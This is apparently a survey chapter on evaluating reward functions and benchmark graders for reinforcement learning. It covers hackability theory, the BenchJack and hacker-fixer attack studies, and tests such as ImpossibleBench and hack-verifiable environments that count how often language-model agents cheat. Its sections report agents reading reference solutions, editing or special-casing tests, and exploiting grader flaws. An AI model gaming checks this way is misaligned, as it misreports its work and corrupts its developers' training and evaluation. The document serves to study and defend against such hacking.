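| Evaluation | Results for more than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward itself is correct, as well as how often the substitute label is |
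| Data | Audits of the reference answers; removal of cheating examples from data that models imitate; the grader's verdicts and code |

When the most common answer in a group is used as the label, most rewards can be correct even if the labels are often wrong. In a study by Zuo and colleagues, only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label and so were correctly marked wrong.

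The margin of error can be expensive to reduce. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that an evaluator can estimate J to within a fraction δ of its value, with 95% confidence, if she has at least

$$m=\frac{2\ln 80}{\delta^2J^2}$$

correct attempts and as many wrong ones. For an estimate within 20%, this is about 880 of each if J is 0.5, but 22,000 of each if J is 0.1. The formula is cautious, and smaller samples will often do. However, even a large random sample can miss a rare trigger. If one wrong attempt in 1,000 contains it, 47% of samples with 747 wrong attempts won't include it at all, so evaluators also have to look for triggers deliberately.

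## Whether the score can be had without the task

A labelled sample of attempts may include none of the exploits an agent discovers in training. Evaluators can look for exploits in advance by attacking the grader themselves. They can also give agents a chance to cheat and count how many take it.

### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a computed reward hackable if some change of policy raises the computed return while lowering the intended one. Formally, there must be two policies π and π′ for which

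$$J_{\text{computed}}(\pi')>J_{\text{computed}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')<J_{\text{intended}}(\pi).$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at one point, but the computed reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its computed return rises from 0 to 1 and its intended return falls from 2 to 1, so the reward is hackable.

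A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safer. If the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, a change that gains a computed point can lose at most one uncounted point, for the kitchen, so the intended return can't fall. But this reward is also hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an average computed return of 0.5 and an intended return of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the computed return rises to 1 and the intended return falls to 1.

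Skalse and colleagues prove that, if random policies are allowed, a computed reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick one of two policies at the start and stick to it. By mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions, this agent can reach any return in between. Suppose a policy's computed return equals that of a mixture with 85% of the best policy, but its intended return equals that of a mixture with only 60%. A mixture with 70% then has a lower computed return than the policy and a higher intended one, so the reward is hackable. To avoid such conflicts, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank policies identically.

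Restricting the comparison to near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. For any finite list of policies, there are always some unhackable rewards that differ from the intended one, but training adjusts a policy's action probabilities continuously and isn't confined to such a list.

The definition therefore can't separate good graders from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless conflicts. A policy might score badly on the computed reward and very well on the intended one, but training is unlikely to find it, just as, in their example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

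*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting a result as hacking when its intended reward falls below a threshold. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites, a reasonable-looking reward is hackable if its best policy has a lower intended return than a reference policy, such as the model before training. This definition is closer to what developers worry about, but it depends on the best policy, which real training may never reach. Evaluators need to know which agents could hack the reward and how easily.

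### Hacking that appears with capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for an Atari game and for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

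In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The intended reward favoured short commutes, while the computed reward favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, but those with larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 85 km/h. If it stays on the slip road, its passengers never arrive, but the other nine cars travel at 100 km/h and the average for all ten rises to 90 km/h.

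In five of the nine cases, the intended return fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, so the drop would have been hard to predict from tests on smaller agents. In the other four cases, greater capability did no harm. For example, one Atari reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also earned more of the game's own points.

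*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined language models' passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro for evidence of deliberate cheating. The most common method of cheating was to find the reference solution in the project's version history.

| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
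| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The comparison covers only tasks that the models passed, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task is no longer counted for that model. This explains little of the improvement from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed. The runs also differed in their access to the network and version history, so the exact percentages don't rank the models fairly.

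The latest models are presumably no worse at finding a solution in a version history, so the rate probably fell because they are less likely to try. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean the benchmark has become secure. If the reference solutions are still accessible, the next model may use them, and reinforcement learning on the same tasks would reward it for doing so.

### Attacking benchmarks with BenchJack

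An evaluator can also look for flaws before any agent exploits them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark, and tried it on ten popular ones. The last column below gives the number of benchmarks on which each class enabled the main exploit. Four benchmarks are counted twice because their exploits combined two classes.

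| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | 4 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on signals that the agent can influence, such as test reports | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent controls | 2 |
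| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the submission can influence a language-model judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack first sets up the benchmark, finds the code that computes the score and identifies where the grader handles material from the agent. It then scans for the eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional programs that search code for risky patterns. Finally, it builds an exploit, then runs and improves it until it scores as high as possible without solving any task. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model being tested.

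BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and WebArena. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in shared grading code can matter more than 50 flaws in individual tasks, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is.

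These scores measure how much an informed attacker could gain, because BenchJack reads the grading code, which an agent normally can't see during a test. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured what agents can do without seeing that code. They gave three frontier models the descriptions of 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without solving the task. A language-model judge then removed honest solutions, which left 3,632 successful hacks. At least one hack succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). They checked the judge's verdicts by hand for the first 49 of these tasks and found no false alarms.

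On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, this blind attack succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all the tasks in Terminal-Bench. The blind figure is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of successful hacks but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as hackable, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two papers probably differ in how they count tasks that appear in several collections.

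### What a failed attack shows

A working exploit proves a flaw exists, because anyone can run it and see the score, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker found nothing with the information and effort available. On one task in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, an attacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the grader reported a 93,862-fold improvement. Attackers who could read the grading code used this trick twice, but it appeared in none of the 49 attempts made without the code.

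An audit can miss an exploit that training finds, because training can involve far more attempts. Suppose an agent finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. An audit of 49 attempts will miss it 95% of the time, while a training run of 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A single success can matter because group relative policy optimisation reinforces rare successes most strongly.

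An exploit that requires several unusual steps and knowledge of hidden code may never affect training, because the policy may never produce it. Builders with limited time should start with exploits that agents find from the task description alone. There is less reason to ignore other exploits on a public benchmark, since the model may have read the grading code in its pretraining data.

### Repairs that reject honest work

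Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when they ran BenchJack again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly hackable. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that a small code change can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place.

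They then alternated attacks and repairs on four better-designed benchmarks. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on each benchmark were hackable, and no task on WebArena or OSWorld was. This is good evidence that repeated repairs stop attacks. But a grader that rejected everything would also have a hack rate of zero, so repairs must be tested against legitimate solutions too.

In each round of Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop, a hacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. A fixer changes the grader to block any successful hack, and a solver then tries the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The hacker can read the grading code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Fixers can share repairs between tasks that use the same grading code.

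For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a cheaper check of whether the reference solution still passed. The loop reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution by the two stronger models in the test. The reference solution didn't use the standard method of submitting a custom program, so the check did not detect that a repair had blocked that method. After the researchers had the two over-strict defences relaxed, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and the known exploits still failed.

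On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a language model did act as solver, blind attacks by a stronger model succeeded 17% of the time after repairs, compared with 39% before. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. If the solver makes only one attempt per repair, a pass shows that some solution still works, but the repair may reject others that worked before. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that stopped agents from faking the result, but the test also rejected honest solutions that slightly changed the model's objective.

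Zeng and colleagues strengthened the check in a later version of their loop, which first moves grading to a separate machine that receives only the agent's output files. Every repair must then pass a review, the repaired grader must accept a stored collection of legitimate solutions, and a new solver must succeed without hints. The last test caught a repair to one task that worked with all 11 stored solutions but blocked a new one, because the grader no longer received a file the new solution needed.

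The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had repaired.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that pass | Original | Separate grading only | After up to 15 rounds of repair | Repairs without the three checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 71.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
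| Attacks with hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Attacks with access to the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% | 57.5% |

The checks preserved most honest solutions with a small loss of security. But an attacker with the grading code still succeeded 63% of the time, so this method can't protect a benchmark from agents that have this code. The attacker's success rate was still falling slowly after 15 rounds.

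Replaying the original exploit isn't enough to test a repair. In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to protected information could leave the same information available through another. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a grader that checks the result can't distinguish the two.

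### Contradictory tasks

Attacks measure what agents can do when told to cheat. To find out whether they cheat without being told to, researchers have built tests in which cheating is easy to count.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the changed test accepts only 3. They told agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. For tasks from SWE-bench, they also confirmed that the original correct solution and an empty one both fail the changed tests.

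When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. On a contradictory version of LiveCodeBench, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, so results from different prompts are not comparable. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and only slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

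*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four more recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, still cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another coding test. A high rate on ImpossibleBench shows that an agent will put passing tests above its instructions when it can't do both, but not how often it cheats when an honest solution exists.

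### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use tasks that agents can solve honestly. There are 30, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, and the reference solutions have about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. Agents can see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combine those features in ways that the specification requires. The measure is

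$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each s is the share of tests passed. An agent that builds what the specification describes should have a gap close to zero.

The clearest case of cheating came from a task to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared the two only by their visible scores.

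Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, the opposite of what the highway example might suggest.

Zhao and colleagues count more than deliberate cheating as reward hacking. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. In training, a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce this program as strongly as a good one. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates is therefore useful for evaluating the grader, but it is poor evidence of whether an agent was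 dishonest.

Adding visible tests doesn't reliably close the gap. With added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler task.

### Monitored shortcuts

Instrumented environments contain a shortcut and a program that records whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) define each shortcut by a function h(o, a), which is 1 if taking action a after observation o counts as a hack and 0 otherwise. They added shortcuts such as a hidden answer file to 21 text games. Twelve models took them in 17.2% of trajectories on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with Wordle, a model that had cheated in one game almost always cheated again in later games played with the same memory.

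*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each has an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, and a monitor records any access to these files. When given no warning, GPT-5.6-Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2 but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini. When explicitly told not to read the folder, Gemini still read it in 16.3% of runs.

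The monitor reliably detects access to the solution files, but whether every access counts as a hack is debatable. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The access rates after a warning are better evidence of misconduct, though they are only lower bounds on cheating because the monitor can't detect other kinds.

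Cheating rates depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of four models in this test and least often on ImpossibleBench. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven frontier agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt about validity reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. To predict cheating in a particular environment, a developer should therefore plant shortcuts like those it might contain.

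### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs, such as cleaning data and analysing logs, with shortcuts that resemble those in ordinary evaluations. For example, one log-analysis task has a file of precomputed answers near the data, although the instructions don't mention it. The system records every command and file access, and fixed rules flag six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader and faking the results of earlier steps. A separate program checks whether the answer is correct, so a run with a correct answer can still be flagged for an exploit. In a manual check, three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit.

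Exploit rates across thirteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and original training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, while V3's was mainly imitation of examples, so the gap suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. Other differences in their later training might also have contributed.

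The smallest rates should be read with caution. The margins of error imply about 275 observations per model, or roughly 70 for each of the four types of task. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one type, but a single exploit in 70 observations would be 1.4%. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

Thaman also protected the grading files, restricted access to other files and checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). These are ordinary precautions, so developers could probably use them to reduce cheating substantially in many existing environments with little effort.

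Exploit rates rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Both studies of monitored shortcuts also found more cheating on harder tasks. This is a problem for builders of training environments, because their customers want tasks that agents rarely solve. A low exploit rate on an easy version of a task is weak evidence about a harder version, so builders should test again whenever they raise the difficulty.

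## Training policies as a test

Attacking a grader tests what an agent can exploit now, but an evaluator has to train an agent to find out what it will learn over thousands of attempts. The evaluator also needs an independent measure of success that training never uses, such as a much larger test suite or human judgements of a sample of attempts.

### The procedure

1. Train several policies that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights of a new network, the order of the tasks and the chance element in the agent's choices.
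2. At regular intervals, score the same attempts with both the computed reward and the independent measure.
3. Test the final policies on tasks that training left out. If training used a reduced environment, test them in the complete one too, because some MobileGym agents did worse there after practising with less data.
4. Compare the results with the model before training and, if possible, with the same algorithm trained on a reward function or environment that the evaluator trusts.

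The evaluator should decide in advance when training will stop. If she instead picks the version that scored best on the independent measure, the result will look better than a developer without that measure could achieve.

| Computed reward | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning the task, at least so far |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | The agent is exploiting the reward |
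| Stays flat | Stays flat | The tasks are too hard or impossible, attempts at the same task all score alike, or the algorithm has bad settings |
| Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | The agent has learned what it can, or the grader now accepts almost everything (the plateau described earlier) |
| Stays flat | Rises | The grader misses real improvements |
| Rises | Rises on training tasks but not on new ones | The agent has learned these particular tasks |

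Each pattern has other possible causes, so the evaluator should read some attempts before acting on it. She should also plot each seed separately. If half the runs reach 80% and the other half stay at zero, the average curve ends at 40%, although no run ended there.

### Whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault

A bad policy may result from a bad reward function, or from an algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. Skalse and colleagues gave this as a reason to compare reward functions directly instead of training policies on them.

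An evaluator can also compare a trained agent with a policy known to be good, such as a hand-written driving program. Suppose the program has a return of 90 and a trained agent that keeps crashing has a return of 120. The reward function is wrong, whatever algorithm produced the agent. If the crashing agent's return is only 30, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the better behaviour. The reward function may still be hard to learn from, which the evaluator can check by trying another algorithm.

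In a small environment, an evaluator can calculate the best policy exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a training algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calculated best policies to see whether reward functions described the task correctly, and trained agents to see how much the results depended on the algorithm.

### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

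Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid world described earlier. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They chose nine possible values for each number and discarded combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions.

They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Training neural networks takes longer, so they compared different algorithms on only 107 functions. The correlation in the table is Kendall's tau-b, the formula used to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

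| What changed | Reward functions | Correlation between rankings | Pairs in the same order, ties aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46–57% |

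The ranking of two reward functions in one setting therefore predicted their ranking in another only slightly better than chance. For example, one function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 runs, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score in the main comparison averages only ten runs. Ranking the functions again in the same setting with new seeds would show how much. The scores also cover the whole of training, so they depend on how fast a policy learns as well as how good it is at the end. The 1,000-run comparisons confirm that large reversals are real, but not that the true correlations are as close to zero as those in the table.

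These results matter for any benchmark whose designers tuned the reward function using only one algorithm. Another algorithm may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. The same problem affects ablation experiments, which remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If the designers tuned the reward with the component in place, removing it may reduce performance even if the component doesn't help under other rewards.

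### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. All had experience of reinforcement learning, though for some this may have been only an advanced course. On average, each person tried 4.1 different reward functions.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. For each arrangement of food and water, the researchers calculated the best policy under the participant's reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the true reward. Poor training can't explain the failures, because the calculation involved no training. Twenty-five of the functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Testing only neighbouring corners would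 have missed 11 of the 16 faulty functions.

The usual mistake was to rate how good each state is without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at almost every step. Of the participants, 83% rated states this way and 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

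The study also reports that 68% of experts overfitted their reward functions, but this is 15 of the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps under any of the three. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition is broad, since a person who tried four functions had nine chances to be counted, from three discarded functions under three algorithms. The finding that 53% failed to encode the task is stronger evidence of bad design.

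### Training a fresh policy on a learned reward

When a reward model learns from human preferences, a policy usually trains alongside it and produces the behaviour that people compare. Researchers often judge the reward model by how well this policy does, but this can be misleading. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, two policies did well although new agents trained on the same rewards failed.

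McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures with a simulated running robot. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using preferences supplied by a program that knew the true reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random starting weights. Across experiments, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

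This is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour. With 8 million steps, the pairs for comparison came mainly from high-reward trajectories, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with and guided new policies poorly. An evaluator who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the reward models that were worst at training new ones.

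In a second environment, the agent earned reward for staying inside one of two rooms. Some new policies trained on a single reward network did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Since the original policy rarely left the inner room, the network's rewards for the outer room were largely arbitrary, and a few were very high. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so only retraining revealed the difference. McKinney and colleagues caution that both environments are simple and that the remedies may not work at larger scale.

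*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new policies on its repaired reward functions for traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic response, and the results were near-optimal in all three. However, the insulin policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repairs. A retraining test should therefore run at least as long as the developer's planned training.

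Training a successful policy in one environment doesn't prove that the reward is right. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined a learned reward whose values clearly differed from the true reward's in a new grid world. Policies trained on the two rewards still had almost identical returns there, since different rewards can favour the same behaviour. But the learned reward would encourage an agent to visit an object that destroys a goal.

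### Whether benchmark scores predict training

Training a language model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually choose one by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three wrong ones.

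The first experiment used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies that a language model had already written. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on seven outside tests, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

Malik and colleagues then trained a language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, averaging around 60 on the tests. Within that range, benchmark scores were little help in choosing a reward model. The paper reports the best version from each set of training runs, which may hide some differences in how reliably the reward models work.

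The policy also improved much less when the reward model had a different lineage from its own. A reward model built on Meta's Llama Instruct often did badly at training a policy from the Tulu family, even if it had a high benchmark score and both descended from the same base model. Training also worked less well when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

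### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks replies. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two replies that the policy writes to the same prompt:

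$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the computed reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in both the computed reward and the true reward.

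Suppose a policy writes each of three replies a third of the time.

| Reply | True reward | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while model 2 gets B and C the wrong way round. A basic training step changes the policy's preference for reply i in proportion to

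$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the reply's probability and $\bar r$ the average score. For reply A, this is 0.02/3 = 0.007 with model 1 and 0.63/3 = 0.21 with model 2. After one step of size 1, the probability of A rises from 33.3% to 33.6% with model 1 and to 40.7% with model 2. The average true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.502 and 0.553 respectively, so the less accurate model teaches about 24 times faster at the start.

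Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 30 would fix the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ widely only for replies that the policy almost never writes. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly.

The language model trained in the main experiment had 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. Compressing the true scores without changing their order produced another reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

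| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from the policy's own replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from other models' replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model worked better than the true reward. After that, variance does not make up for inaccuracy, because the gains from learned models level off sooner and may reverse as the policy exploits their errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only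 six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to make the point.

Group relative policy optimisation removes much of the problem in the three-reply example. It divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so reply A gets an advantage of 1.22 with model 1 and 1.41 with model 2. The main experiment used an algorithm without this step. But the division only helps if small differences between scores are meaningful. If a judge's scores vary at random by 0.05, the algorithm will enlarge that noise along with model 1's differences of 0.02.

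An evaluator can measure accuracy and variance before training, but must use replies from the policy to be trained. Public benchmarks use replies from other sources, which may be why their scores predict training results poorly.

### Training in broken environments

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) measured how faulty environments affect learning. A language model generated 500 simulated websites for purposes such as shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. A search found a sequence of actions that completed the task in only 48.6% of cases. In one shop, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another, the "add to cart" button didn't add anything to the cart, and no button could place the order.

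Simple rules that looked for broken links and invalid data raised the share of executable tasks to 53.2%. A system of language-model checkers and automatic repairs raised it to 94.8%, taking about 18 minutes per website. Because the repair system had used the same kind of search, the researchers also checked a sample of tasks with a separately written search program (92.9%) and by hand (91.7%).

The trained policies were small, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and were tested on three outside benchmarks. The WebArena test used a subset of tasks that an agent can complete from the page's text and structure.

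| Outside benchmark | Trained on raw websites | Trained on repaired websites, reward for success only | Trained on repaired websites, reward for progress too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (subset) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

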